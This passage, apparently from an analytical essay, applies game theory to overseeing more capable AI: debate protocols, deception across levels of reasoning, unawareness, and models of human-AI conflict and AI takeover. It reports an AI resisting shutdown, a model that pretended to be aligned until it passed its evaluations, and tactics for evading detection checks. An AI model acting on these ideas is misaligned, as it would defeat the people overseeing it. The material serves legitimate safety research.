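An earlier protocol, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. The judge still reads only a small part, but the debaters can no longer narrow the debate to the disputed steps, so the method covers fewer problems.

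In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice has to pick a claim he has misjudged and say whether his figure is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten ranges contains the number's smallest factor, neither debater knows which, and Bob gives each range a 10 percent chance. If Alice picks a range at random and says his figure is too high, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is zero, so she can't profit from a flaw that neither of them can find.

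An honest Alice must be able to answer all her own sub-claims. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims have little effect on the conclusion. The protocol rejects a true claim that has only unstable arguments. Bob's guarantee holds on average over many questions, and his winning strategy depends on Alice's, which makes her the leader in a Stackelberg equilibrium. His computation also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims at each step, so each step can have only a few. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

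Li and colleagues remove several of these restrictions. In their protocol, Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether her argument depends too heavily on any few of them. If it does, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that one.

Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and claims that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim. If she had claimed exactly 50 papers, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it would fall to 1 in 50. A rule against such fragile arguments stops Alice from hiding a decisive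 lie among many true claims.

In general, let ρ be the highest sensitivity that the protocol allows and d the number of levels in the debate. Sensitivity measures how easily a few mistakes can change the result, and is about 4 for 66 papers and 50 for 50 papers. If Alice's original answer is false, each run catches her with probability at least

1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of catching a dishonest Alice in one run is 1/64. After 300 runs, the chance that she is still uncaught is below 1 percent. Checking every bottom-level claim would mean judging almost a million. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, so repetition doesn't hurt her.

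Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters here, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements without knowing how people reach them. If every way of breaking down the claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each step, and the final questions all differ, then reliably finding a flaw takes a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ.

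These theorems treat human judgement as fixed and correct. If the judge made random mistakes on 1 percent of the final questions, an honest Alice would fail at least one of 300 runs about 95 percent of the time. Allowing a few failures would protect her, but telling her apart from a liar would then take many more runs. Consistent mistakes are harder to fix, because the protocol would reward a debater who predicted the judge's errors instead of telling the truth. And if a debater can change the judge's mind about the final question, the guarantee no longer applies.

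The debaters must also keep working against each other. If Bob benefited from Alice's success, he could deliberately pick her true claims. But in this protocol the judge's own computer might replace Bob, since he only solves an optimisation problem and makes a random choice. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) argues more generally that any debate in which an honest opponent needs only modest computing power reduces to an argument with a single prover and the same guarantees.

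Experiments with language models give debate modest support. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews tests in which the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. In those tests, debate could beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Gains were smaller in later tests in mathematics, coding and logic. Some comparisons may also overstate debate's advantage, because they make the consultant defend an answer it would not have chosen.

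## Where equilibrium analysis stops applying

Many of the results so far describe what happens in equilibrium. Nash proved that an equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. Whether they do depends on what they know about each other, and a large difference in capability makes much of that knowledge one-sided.

### What the players must know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what knowledge is enough for players' strategies to form an equilibrium. In the simplest case, it is enough that each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows which strategies the others have chosen.

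People rarely know each other's choices in advance, so the main results concern what players expect. Aumann and Brandenburger treat a mixed strategy as one player's uncertain belief about what another will do, which they call a conjecture. In Chicken, for example, each driver picks a definite action, and "swerves with probability 1/2" describes the other driver's uncertainty about it. In a two-player game, the conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures.

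Suppose one driver in Chicken thinks the other will swerve with probability 0.6. Going straight is then worth 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 to her and swerving is worth 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, so she will go straight. If he knows her payoffs, her rationality and her conjecture, he can do the same calculation and be sure she will go straight. He can be unsure what she will do only if she is indifferent, which requires her to think he will swerve with probability 1/2. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the only possible conjectures are those of Chicken's three equilibria.

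These conditions are weaker than game theorists had supposed. With two players, each must know the relevant facts, but neither has to know that the other knows them. Aumann had written in 1987 that common knowledge of the model underlies all of game theory, and he withdrew the claim in this paper. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that their beliefs come from a common prior and that their conjectures be common knowledge. Players can reach an equilibrium by chance without meeting any of these conditions, but Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that the theorems fail if any condition is dropped.

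They concede that knowing what someone else thinks is a strong assumption. In their example of how it could hold, a car buyer knows the statistics from which a salesman forms his expectations about customers. A seller with a detailed model of this particular buyer might instead know exactly what she expected, while she would have little idea what it expected of her.

### Why rational players may not learn to predict each other

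Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who lack this knowledge at the start can acquire it through repeated play. Each player's initial beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategy the other player really uses. Rational players who update by Bayes' rule then learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium.

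*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that the condition is hard to meet. The 1996 working version illustrates the problem with Matching Pennies. Each player thinks the other must be doing one of three things: flipping a fair coin every round, always showing heads or always showing tails. The obvious plan for the player who wants the coins to match is to see what the other shows first and show the same side from then on. The player who wants them to differ can plan to show the opposite of the matcher's first move.

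Suppose both players start with heads. From the second round on, the matcher shows heads and the other player shows tails, so the matcher loses every time. After the second round, he has seen both sides of her coin, and the only explanation he considers that fits is that she is flipping it. Heads and tails do equally well against a fair coin, so he keeps showing heads. After 20 more losses he still believes she is flipping a fair coin, although one would produce such a run only about once in a million times.

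Both players respond optimally to their beliefs, but each uses a plan that the other had ruled out. Adding those plans to the list each player considers doesn't help, because the best response to the longer list is more complicated still. Listing every possible strategy doesn't help either, because for any forecasting rule, some opponent shows heads whenever the rule gives heads a 50% chance or less, and tails otherwise. The rule's forecast is then always off by at least 50 percentage points.

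Nachbar proved that this conflict between predicting and optimising arises in many games if the list of strategies treats both players and their actions alike, and generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). But Norman found in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games, if they only need to be able to learn optimal play rather than every strategy on the list.

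Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, dropped all restrictions on the players' beliefs and learning rules. They assumed that neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. In their version of Matching Pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat that depends on how the coins fell, such as an ice cream cone for two heads or a milk shake for two tails.

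Suppose both players predict well. They can't both be certain to show a particular side, because each would foresee the other's choice and one of them would want to switch. So at least one must randomise, and a rational player does that only if both sides are exactly equally good for her. If she thinks the other will show heads with probability 0.127, for example, her values for the four treats must make her two options exactly equal at that probability. She can have only finitely many possible forecasts by any given round, but her values could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance of exact equality is zero.

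Foster and Young proved that the conclusion also holds for players who plan ahead, in a class of games close to zero-sum. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other's play. An outside observer may still find that the players choose heads and tails about as often as they would in equilibrium.

Under the theorem, one player can still learn to predict the other. In Nachbar's example, the player who wants the coins to differ soon predicts the matcher almost perfectly, while the matcher never learns to predict her. He could have protected himself by flipping a coin, but his beliefs gave him no reason to. Foster and Young assume that players learn only from each other's actions. A far more capable player might already know an opponent's tastes from records of past behaviour, or read the opponent's intentions in other ways. In Ismail's theorem, the human has that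 kind of access.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein give every player access to the same imaginary device, called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about whether a program will produce a certain output with more than a given probability, even if that program also consults the oracle. When the probability exactly equals the given figure, the oracle may answer at random. This prevents the contradictions that could otherwise arise when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

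Programs that can consult the oracle can carry out every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about such programs, so the list includes the strategies that rational players would choose. Leike and colleagues showed that players approach equilibrium if they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act on it for a while. But the solution assumes that the players are equals. Real programs can only approximate the oracle, and the result guarantees nothing for a player whose approximation is much worse than her opponent's.

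Prediction also raises a problem with the definition of equilibrium, which requires that no player could gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, argues that this is the wrong comparison if the others would foresee the change. For players who predict each other perfectly, Fourny instead proposes repeatedly removing any outcome that gives a player less than she could guarantee herself among the outcomes that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, so the two outcomes in which someone gets 0 are removed first. Cooperating now leads to 3 and defecting to 1, so mutual defection is removed next and only mutual cooperation remains.

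In Chicken, the same procedure eliminates every outcome. Once the crash is ruled out, going straight guarantees a driver 4, and no outcome gives both drivers 4. The approach is also risky for a player who wrongly believes that prediction is mutual. She will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and a partner that doesn't share her belief can defect and get 5.

### Different depths of reasoning

Equilibrium analysis also assumes that players reason about each other to the end, rather than stopping after a step or two. In the guessing game, each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone expects an average of 50, everyone should guess 33. But if everyone guesses 33, everyone should guess 22 instead, and so on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

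Real groups don't start at the equilibrium of zero. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, with many close to 33 or 22. Guesses fell towards zero when the same group played again.

Level-k models explain this by assuming that people take a limited number of steps. A level-0 player guesses without thinking about the others, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, each player instead responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits behaviour in many games. With that average, the two models give these guesses:

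| Steps of reasoning | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50 | 50 |
| **1** | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| **2** | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| **3** | 14.8 | 23.9 |

A player who understood Nagel's groups would have guessed about 25 in the first round, while someone who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost. A more capable player therefore gains against people by estimating how many steps of reasoning they take, and an analyst who assumes equilibrium will misjudge both that player and the people.

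In both models, a player cannot represent someone who reasons further than she does. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates the consequences in a 12-round game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth, and both get nothing if she refuses. The receiver thinks the sender might be making random offers, or might be selfish and raise its offers when she refuses. She should accept whatever a random sender offers but hold out for more from a selfish one.

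A sender that can simulate the receiver's reasoning starts with a fairly generous offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts them sharply, and she keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to produce that series of offers as any other. The sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than she expected, depending on its preferences.

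She can still notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is. Alon and colleagues let her compare the sender's behaviour with simulations of every kind of sender she can imagine. She checks whether the offers vary as much as expected and whether her total earnings are within the expected range. If no kind of sender passes both checks, she stops relying on her model. In this game she refuses every offer, and in a zero-sum game she plays her maximin strategy.

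A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose the sender offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 in each of the other 11 rounds, for a total of 1.6. A random sender's offers would total 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the receiver refuses further offers once her total is on course to end more than two standard deviations below that average, the sender has to give her about 3.8 to keep her in the game. In one of the paper's simulations, the checks reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to hers by more than 40 percent.

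The receiver's threat to refuse works because she is committed to it, even though refusing also costs her money. But a sender who reasons more deeply than she does can work out when the alarm would sound and stay just within the limits. Strict limits also cause false alarms, which in the simulations could leave the receiver with almost nothing when the sender's offers really were random.

### A move missing from the description

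The receiver knew every move that the sender could make, even though she misread its intentions. A player may also leave a move out of her description of the game altogether. Suppose a driver in Chicken chooses first and the other driver sees her choice. It has never occurred to her that the other side could send an empty car by remote control. Her payoff comes first:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight | Other sends an empty car |
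|---|---|---|---|
| **She swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 3.5 |
| **She goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 2.5 |

She knows about only the first two columns, so by backward induction she goes straight, expecting the other driver to swerve and leave her with 4. Instead it sends the empty car, because it would rather lose a car than give way (a payoff of 2.5 against 2), and she gets 1. If she had known about the third column, she would have swerved and got 2.

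The usual way to model knowledge can't capture her mistake. It starts from a single list of possible states of the world, and Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that such models can't usefully represent unawareness. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper solved this by using several lists, some more detailed than others. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, and separately Yossi Feinberg, modeled what each player thinks the game is, what she thinks the others think it is, and so on. In the example, the other driver sees all three columns and knows that she sees two, while she thinks that both of them see two.

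Halpern and Rêgo defined an equilibrium for such games, in which each player does the best she can in the game as she sees it. Here the driver can go straight in equilibrium, but only because she wrongly expects the other driver to swerve. Heifetz and colleagues preferred a weaker concept, rationalizability, which requires only that players respond sensibly to some reasonable belief about the others. A player who has just discovered a new move has no experience of how people use it, so there is little reason to expect an equilibrium.

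She can't insure herself by assigning a probability to the empty car itself. She can only assign a probability q to "something I haven't thought of". Suppose she assumes that swerving is always worth at least 2, and that going straight is worth 4 normally but w if there is a surprise. If she counts swerving as 2, going straight is better when 4(1 − q) + wq > 2, or

q < 2/(4 − w).

If w is 1, as in an ordinary crash, she should go straight unless the chance of a surprise is at least 67 percent. If w is −16, the threshold is 10 percent. But w depends on a move she can't describe, so she has little basis for choosing between these figures. She may even be wrong about which action is safer, because the missing move could be to block the lane she would swerve into.

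It still helps her to know that her description of the game may be incomplete. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with "virtual moves", which stand for whatever the player hasn't thought of, and she estimates their payoffs. She might base the estimates on how often similar opponents have surprised her and how much she lost. She can also learn from moves that make no sense in her version of the game. In Chicken, if the other driver speeds up after she has locked her steering wheel, it may know something she doesn't, but the warning comes too late for her to swerve. She therefore does better to choose moves she can take back, or to keep the stakes low.

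A more capable player can also exploit this caution. If w is 1, the other driver can raise its payoff from 2 to 4 without having a hidden move, by convincing her that the chance it has one is above 67 percent.

### Changeable preferences and multiple equilibria

A bribe changes what a player gets but not what she wants, so equilibrium analysis can still handle it. If another player can change what she wants, her payoffs no longer provide a fixed standard for judging outcomes. Suppose the other driver in ordinary Chicken talks to her for months and brings her to admire people who give way. Her payoff for swerving when the other driver goes straight rises from 2 to 5. She now happily swerves, and the other driver gets 4. This outcome is better for her than any in the original game if judged by her new preferences, but it is worth only 2 to her if judged by her old ones.

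Comparing her payoff with her security value doesn't show whether the change harmed her. Her security value has risen from 2 to 3.4, which she can guarantee by swerving 60 percent of the time. It rose only because it is now calculated from the preferences the other driver gave her.

A modeller can restore a well-defined game by treating a person's earlier and later selves as two players and the conversations that change her preferences as moves. If her earlier self foresees the result, she can avoid the conversations. The model still doesn't determine which self's payoffs should count, and people welcome some changes of preference, such as learning to enjoy music. The same problem arises in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which compares eight definitions of serving a user whose preferences an AI system can influence, and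 finds that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too risk-averse.

Even when preferences are fixed, a game may have many equilibria. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions ensure that the players' conjectures form an equilibrium, but they don't determine which one. If each driver in Chicken plays their part of the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and crash. Knowing only the payoffs and that both drivers are rational isn't enough to rule out any outcome, because each action is a best response to something the other driver might do. When a game is repeated, the folk theorem allows even more outcomes.

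When a game has several equilibria, something outside the payoffs, such as a custom, a past pattern of play or a public announcement, has to determine which one the players reach. A more capable player may be better at supplying it. Equilibrium analysis can then identify the outcomes that would last once everyone expected them, but to explain why one of them came about, we have to look at how that player shaped the others' expectations.

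### What holds without equilibrium

A security value doesn't depend on what the other player knows or wants, or on how deeply it reasons. Swerving in Chicken guarantees a payoff of at least 2 against any opponent, even an omniscient one. A guarantee that relies on chance, as in Matching Pennies, is weaker because it fails against an opponent who can foresee each flip.

Dominance also rules out some choices without any assumption about the other players' reasoning. In the guessing game, the average can't exceed 100, so the target of two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, and a higher guess is never better than 66.7. But dominance compares actions while holding the other player's move fixed, so it is the wrong guide for a suspect in a prisoner's dilemma if the other suspect can predict her choice and is committed to copying it. Her security value is still 1, because it already allows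 for any reaction by the other suspect.

Both methods require a correct description of the game. Swerving still guarantees 2 against the empty car, but it wouldn't if the lane were blocked. If a player has overlooked some of her opponent's moves, her true security value can't be higher than the one she calculated, and it may be much lower. Her calculation can be too pessimistic only if she has overlooked moves of her own or underestimated her payoffs.

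Fixed and enforceable rules make the possible moves easier to list, but the list can still be incomplete. For example, the usual proof that honest bidding is best in a VCG auction doesn't cover a bidder who opens a second account. In months of open-ended conversation with a more capable player, there is no list of moves from which to calculate a guarantee.

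## Conflict between people and more capable AI

Writers on AI risk have mostly borrowed the simpler parts of game theory. Some treat people and AI systems as two sides in a prisoner's dilemma and look for changes to the payoffs that would prevent conflict. Others ask whether people could hold their position by copying whatever a more capable rival does. Both approaches assume that people's actions can still benefit or harm the AI, which not everyone accepts.

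### People and AI in a prisoner's dilemma

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) present what they believe is the first formal game-theoretic model of competition between people and AGI. The model treats "humans" as one player and "AIs" as the other, as models of war often treat each country as one player. Salib and Goldstein argue that millions of copies of one system, with identical goals and the ability to coordinate, would act like a single decision-maker.

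The AI in the model can reason strategically and has goals that partly conflict with people's. It is also moderately powerful, meaning it has some chance of escaping or defeating human control but would take a serious risk by trying.

Under current law, AI systems are property, so an owner may shut one down or reprogram it at will. An owner whose AI shares 40 percent of her goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent. The AI can't pursue its current goals if she shuts it down or changes them, so it has reason to resist. Police and governments would take her side, which gives the AI reason to treat them as opponents too.

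Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side does best to disempower or destroy the other permanently, whatever the other does. With the numbers used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, and people's payoff first, the game is:

| | AIs stay peaceful | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Repetition doesn't help here, because a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate.

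The weakest step is treating humanity as one player. Salib and Goldstein themselves point out that the owner gets the benefit of shutting an AI down while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. If people could act as one, they would take that risk into account and might restrain the owner. The model also depends on a surprise attack being worth more than peace. If the attacker loses more than 2 points by fighting even when the other side is unprepared, attacking a peaceful opponent brings less than 3, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

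### Trade as a way out

Salib and Goldstein reject two legal remedies before proposing their own. Threatening AIs with punishment for bad behaviour would add little deterrence, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has little more to lose. Giving AIs a right not to be shut down would help them roughly as much as it hurt people. Suppose such a right moves t points from people to AIs when both are peaceful. AIs then prefer peace to a surprise attack only if 3 + t is at least 5, and people only if 3 − t is at least 5, so no value of t makes both prefer peace. People also couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting the right as AI systems became more capable.

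They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court could enforce it after an attack. But people could give AIs computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer, and enforce billions of smaller bargains like it. Each bargain would leave both sides better off, and an attack would end them all.

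Let V be the total value of future trade to each side. If V is 4, the game becomes:

| | AIs stay peaceful | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 7, 7 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Peace is now the best response to peace. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so this is a Stag Hunt with two equilibria. In Clifton's terms, trade has removed the greed but not the fear. If a player thinks the other will stay peaceful with probability p, peace is worth (3 + V)p and attacking is worth 5p + (1 − p), so peace is better when

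p > 1/(V − 1).

When trade is worth 4 (V = 4), each side will stay peaceful only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do the same. If trade were worth only 2, each side would have to be certain that the other would stay peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help even when nobody can enforce it, because it gives millions of people a shared expectation of what everyone else will do. That is a good reason to think law could affect which of the two equilibria the players reach.

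A change in power is harder to deal with. Suppose everyone knows that in a few years a surprise attack will be worth 8 to the AIs instead of 5. The AIs will then prefer attacking to peace, which is worth 7, and they can't credibly promise now that they won't attack. People who foresee this have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein raise the same problem against a right not to be shut down, except that there it is people who can't make a credible promise. They don't claim that private-law rights would remove the danger, but they regard these rights as a foundation for legal duties that AIs would owe directly.

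### Copying a rival's strategy

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a more hopeful possibility called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, where two players take turns placing stones and a draw is impossible. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy herself, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player must have the winning strategy.

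Christiano applied the idea to competition for influence over the long-run future. If an AI with its own goals found a way to gain influence, people with similar resources and AI systems on their side could do something equally effective. A group that starts with 60 percent of the world's resources would then end up with about 60 percent of the influence.

Copying a rival's strategy works in some simple contests. Suppose people control 75 equal units of resources, a rival controls 25, and they compete for a prize worth 100 under rules that treat every unit alike. People can divide their units into three blocks of 25 and use the rival's strategy for each block, making any random choices independently. All four blocks are then in the same position, so each wins 25 on average, and people win an average of 75 in total.

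Copying may not protect the smaller side. If the rival has 75 units and a majority can vote itself the whole prize, people get nothing, even though the rules treat every unit alike.

The argument also assumes that people can find the rival's strategy and carry it out. The proof about Hex shows that the first player has a winning strategy but doesn't identify it, so on a large board a person who moves first can still lose to a strong program. Christiano listed 11 ways the assumption might fail. People may be too divided to carry out a plan that a single AI could follow, and the precautions that keep their own AI systems safe may make those systems less effective.

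Some strategies also hurt people more than they hurt an AI. An AI might survive a pandemic or famine it caused, but people couldn't threaten it with either. The AI is like a driver in Chicken who gets a payoff of 2.5 from a crash instead of 1. That driver does best by going straight whatever the other driver does, so the other driver has to swerve.

Persuasion is particularly hard to counter if it works on people but not on the AI. Suppose people and an unaligned AI each control half of the world's resources. Each year the AI persuades the owners of 5 percent of the people's remaining share to serve its aims. After ten years, people control about 30 percent of all resources. They could use an equally persuasive AI to win some of the owners back, but they might be unable to change the rival AI's goals. In that case, the two sides would eventually split the owners evenly, leaving people with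 25 percent of all resources and the AI with 75 percent.

The assumption is therefore more useful as a list of requirements than as a prediction. To keep influence in proportion to their resources, people would need AI systems about as capable as the rival's, agreement on how to use them, and some protection against persuasion.

### An AI that needs nothing from people

An AI might be so capable that it could take what it wanted at no risk to itself, whatever people did. It would then face an ordinary decision rather than a game. Threats, promises and offers of trade would have no effect, and the outcome for people would depend on what the AI wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that this may be true of what they call high-power systems, and limit their model to moderate ones, which they expect to be more common in the short and medium term.

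They also reply that an AI could far exceed human abilities and still gain from trade because of comparative advantage, the principle that each side gains by doing the work for which it gives up the least other work. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 designs or carry out 100 repairs, while a person can produce one design or carry out two repairs. For each repair, the AI gives up 10 designs, but the person gives up only half a design. If the AI trades 5 designs for each repair, the person gets 10 designs for an hour's work instead of 1. The AI gets two repairs for 10 designs, when doing them itself would have meant giving up 20.

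The AI does better by trading with the person than by ignoring her, but it could also take what she has. If the land and energy that support her for an hour could run machines that produce 50 designs, the AI would gain more by taking that land and energy than by trading, which gains it 10 designs. Comparative advantage therefore protects people only while the AI would lose more than it gained by seizing their resources. Salib and Goldstein claim only that trade could remain worthwhile for much longer than many expect.

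If an AI far more capable than people gains power gradually, it passes through a stage in which it still depends on them. People can influence it strategically only before that stage ends.

### Bargaining with incomplete information

Clifton draws on research into why countries fight. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational countries might go to war even though a settlement would leave both better off. They may be unable to commit to the settlement, they may be unable to divide what is at stake, or each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't and have reason to misrepresent them.

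A large gap in capability could make the problem of private information worse. Suppose people and an AI dispute resources worth 100, and fighting would cost each side 10. The AI knows that it would win 90 percent of the time, so it expects 80 from fighting and would give up at most 20 to avoid it. People think the odds are even, so they expect 40 from fighting and won't accept less. No division is acceptable to both, so they fight, and people's true expected payoff is 0. Both would have been better off if people had accepted 15.

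The AI would like to convince people of its strength, but it would make the same claim if it were bluffing. Clifton discusses a simulator that both sides trust to estimate who would win a conflict. That would be difficult here, because people might not be able to check a simulator that the AI had built or could have tampered with.

More transparency can increase danger as well as reduce it. A country that watches a rival closely may notice a doomsday device before it is finished, but a player who is easy to observe can make more effective threats. Clifton therefore asks which kinds of transparency would slow a commitment race and which would speed it up.

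Clifton also mentions surrogate goals, a proposal for making threats less harmful. A person could design her AI agent to care as much about preventing some harmless event as about protecting the things she values, and to respond to threats against either in the same way. A threatener trying to extort concessions might then threaten to cause that event instead. If the agent refused and the threatener went ahead, she would lose nothing she valued. The method works only if the threatener both believes the agent really has the new goal and has no reason to prefer the old target.

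### Agents that are almost aligned

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows that giving every AI system goals very close to people's own may not be enough to avoid conflict when several systems interact.

In their example, two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and people care only about its quality. Each agent also cares about the service's quality, but gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, or 2 if both choose the same level.

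If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. If both choose 6, each gets 8, and one that drops to 5 gets 9. The same reasoning applies at every level, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Each agent then gets 2, and people get a quality of 0 instead of 7. Adding more quality levels while keeping the same bonus would bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to people's, relative to the whole scale, without changing the result.

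Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest several ways AI agents might still cooperate, including reading each other's code and giving up options in small, verifiable steps. They also consider agents that can simulate one another. In a trust game, one player can give another $10, which is tripled to $30, and the second player can then return some of it. Without simulation, the second player would keep everything, so the first gives nothing.

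Now suppose the first player is a person and the second is an AI. With probability s, the person first runs a copy of the AI to see what it would do. She gives the AI nothing if the copy keeps all the money, and otherwise gives it the $10. An AI whose policy is to return $15 always ends up with $15. One whose policy is to keep everything averages 30(1 − s) dollars, so returning $15 earns the AI more when s is above one-half.

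This would let a less capable player hold a more capable one to a bargain, but only if the AI can't tell when it is being tested. In one experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, Anthropic deliberately made a misaligned version of its Claude model, which decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. An AI that could recognise every test would pass them all and keep the $30 when it wasn't being tested.

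### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI has already overtaken people in persuasion, one of the abilities behind manipulation. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

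| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **132 randomly chosen people** | None | 4.7 |
| **19 professional canvassers** | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| **87 top performers in a persuasion tournament** | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| **56 elite debaters** | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| **43 of the debaters after coaching** | About 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
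| **AI models** | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. The AI's estimated effect was larger than any individual persuader's. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

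Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per message nearly instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, people and AI alike, those who made more claims persuaded more.

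Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A Bayesian receiver who knew how the claims were produced would discount them. These participants may have acted more like the judge who counts six reports of one test as six pieces of evidence, but the experiments can't show why the number of claims mattered.

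The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. A single conversation is therefore a weak way to change someone's mind permanently, but an AI system that talks to people every day could try repeatedly.

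*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on how much more persuasive an AI becomes when it knows about its listener. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while earlier work by Hackenburg's group found only small effects from personalisation.

### Language models in repeated games

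Persuasion experiments measure what AI can do when told to persuade, while experiments with games give some idea of how it plays when left to choose. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, recording 826,990 decisions. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning. But in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs as in the earlier examples, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

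A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across generations of OpenAI's smaller models, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Cooperation rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over four generations of Google's Flash models.

The models also differed in the last of ten rounds, when nobody could punish a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. A partner who foresaw this would do better to defect in round nine, earning 5 instead of 3 in that round and 1 in round ten either way.

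These results are evidence against simply assuming that more capable systems will defect, or that they will cooperate. They also show that a model's past behaviour doesn't reliably predict its successor's, so a good reputation may no longer be deserved after an update.

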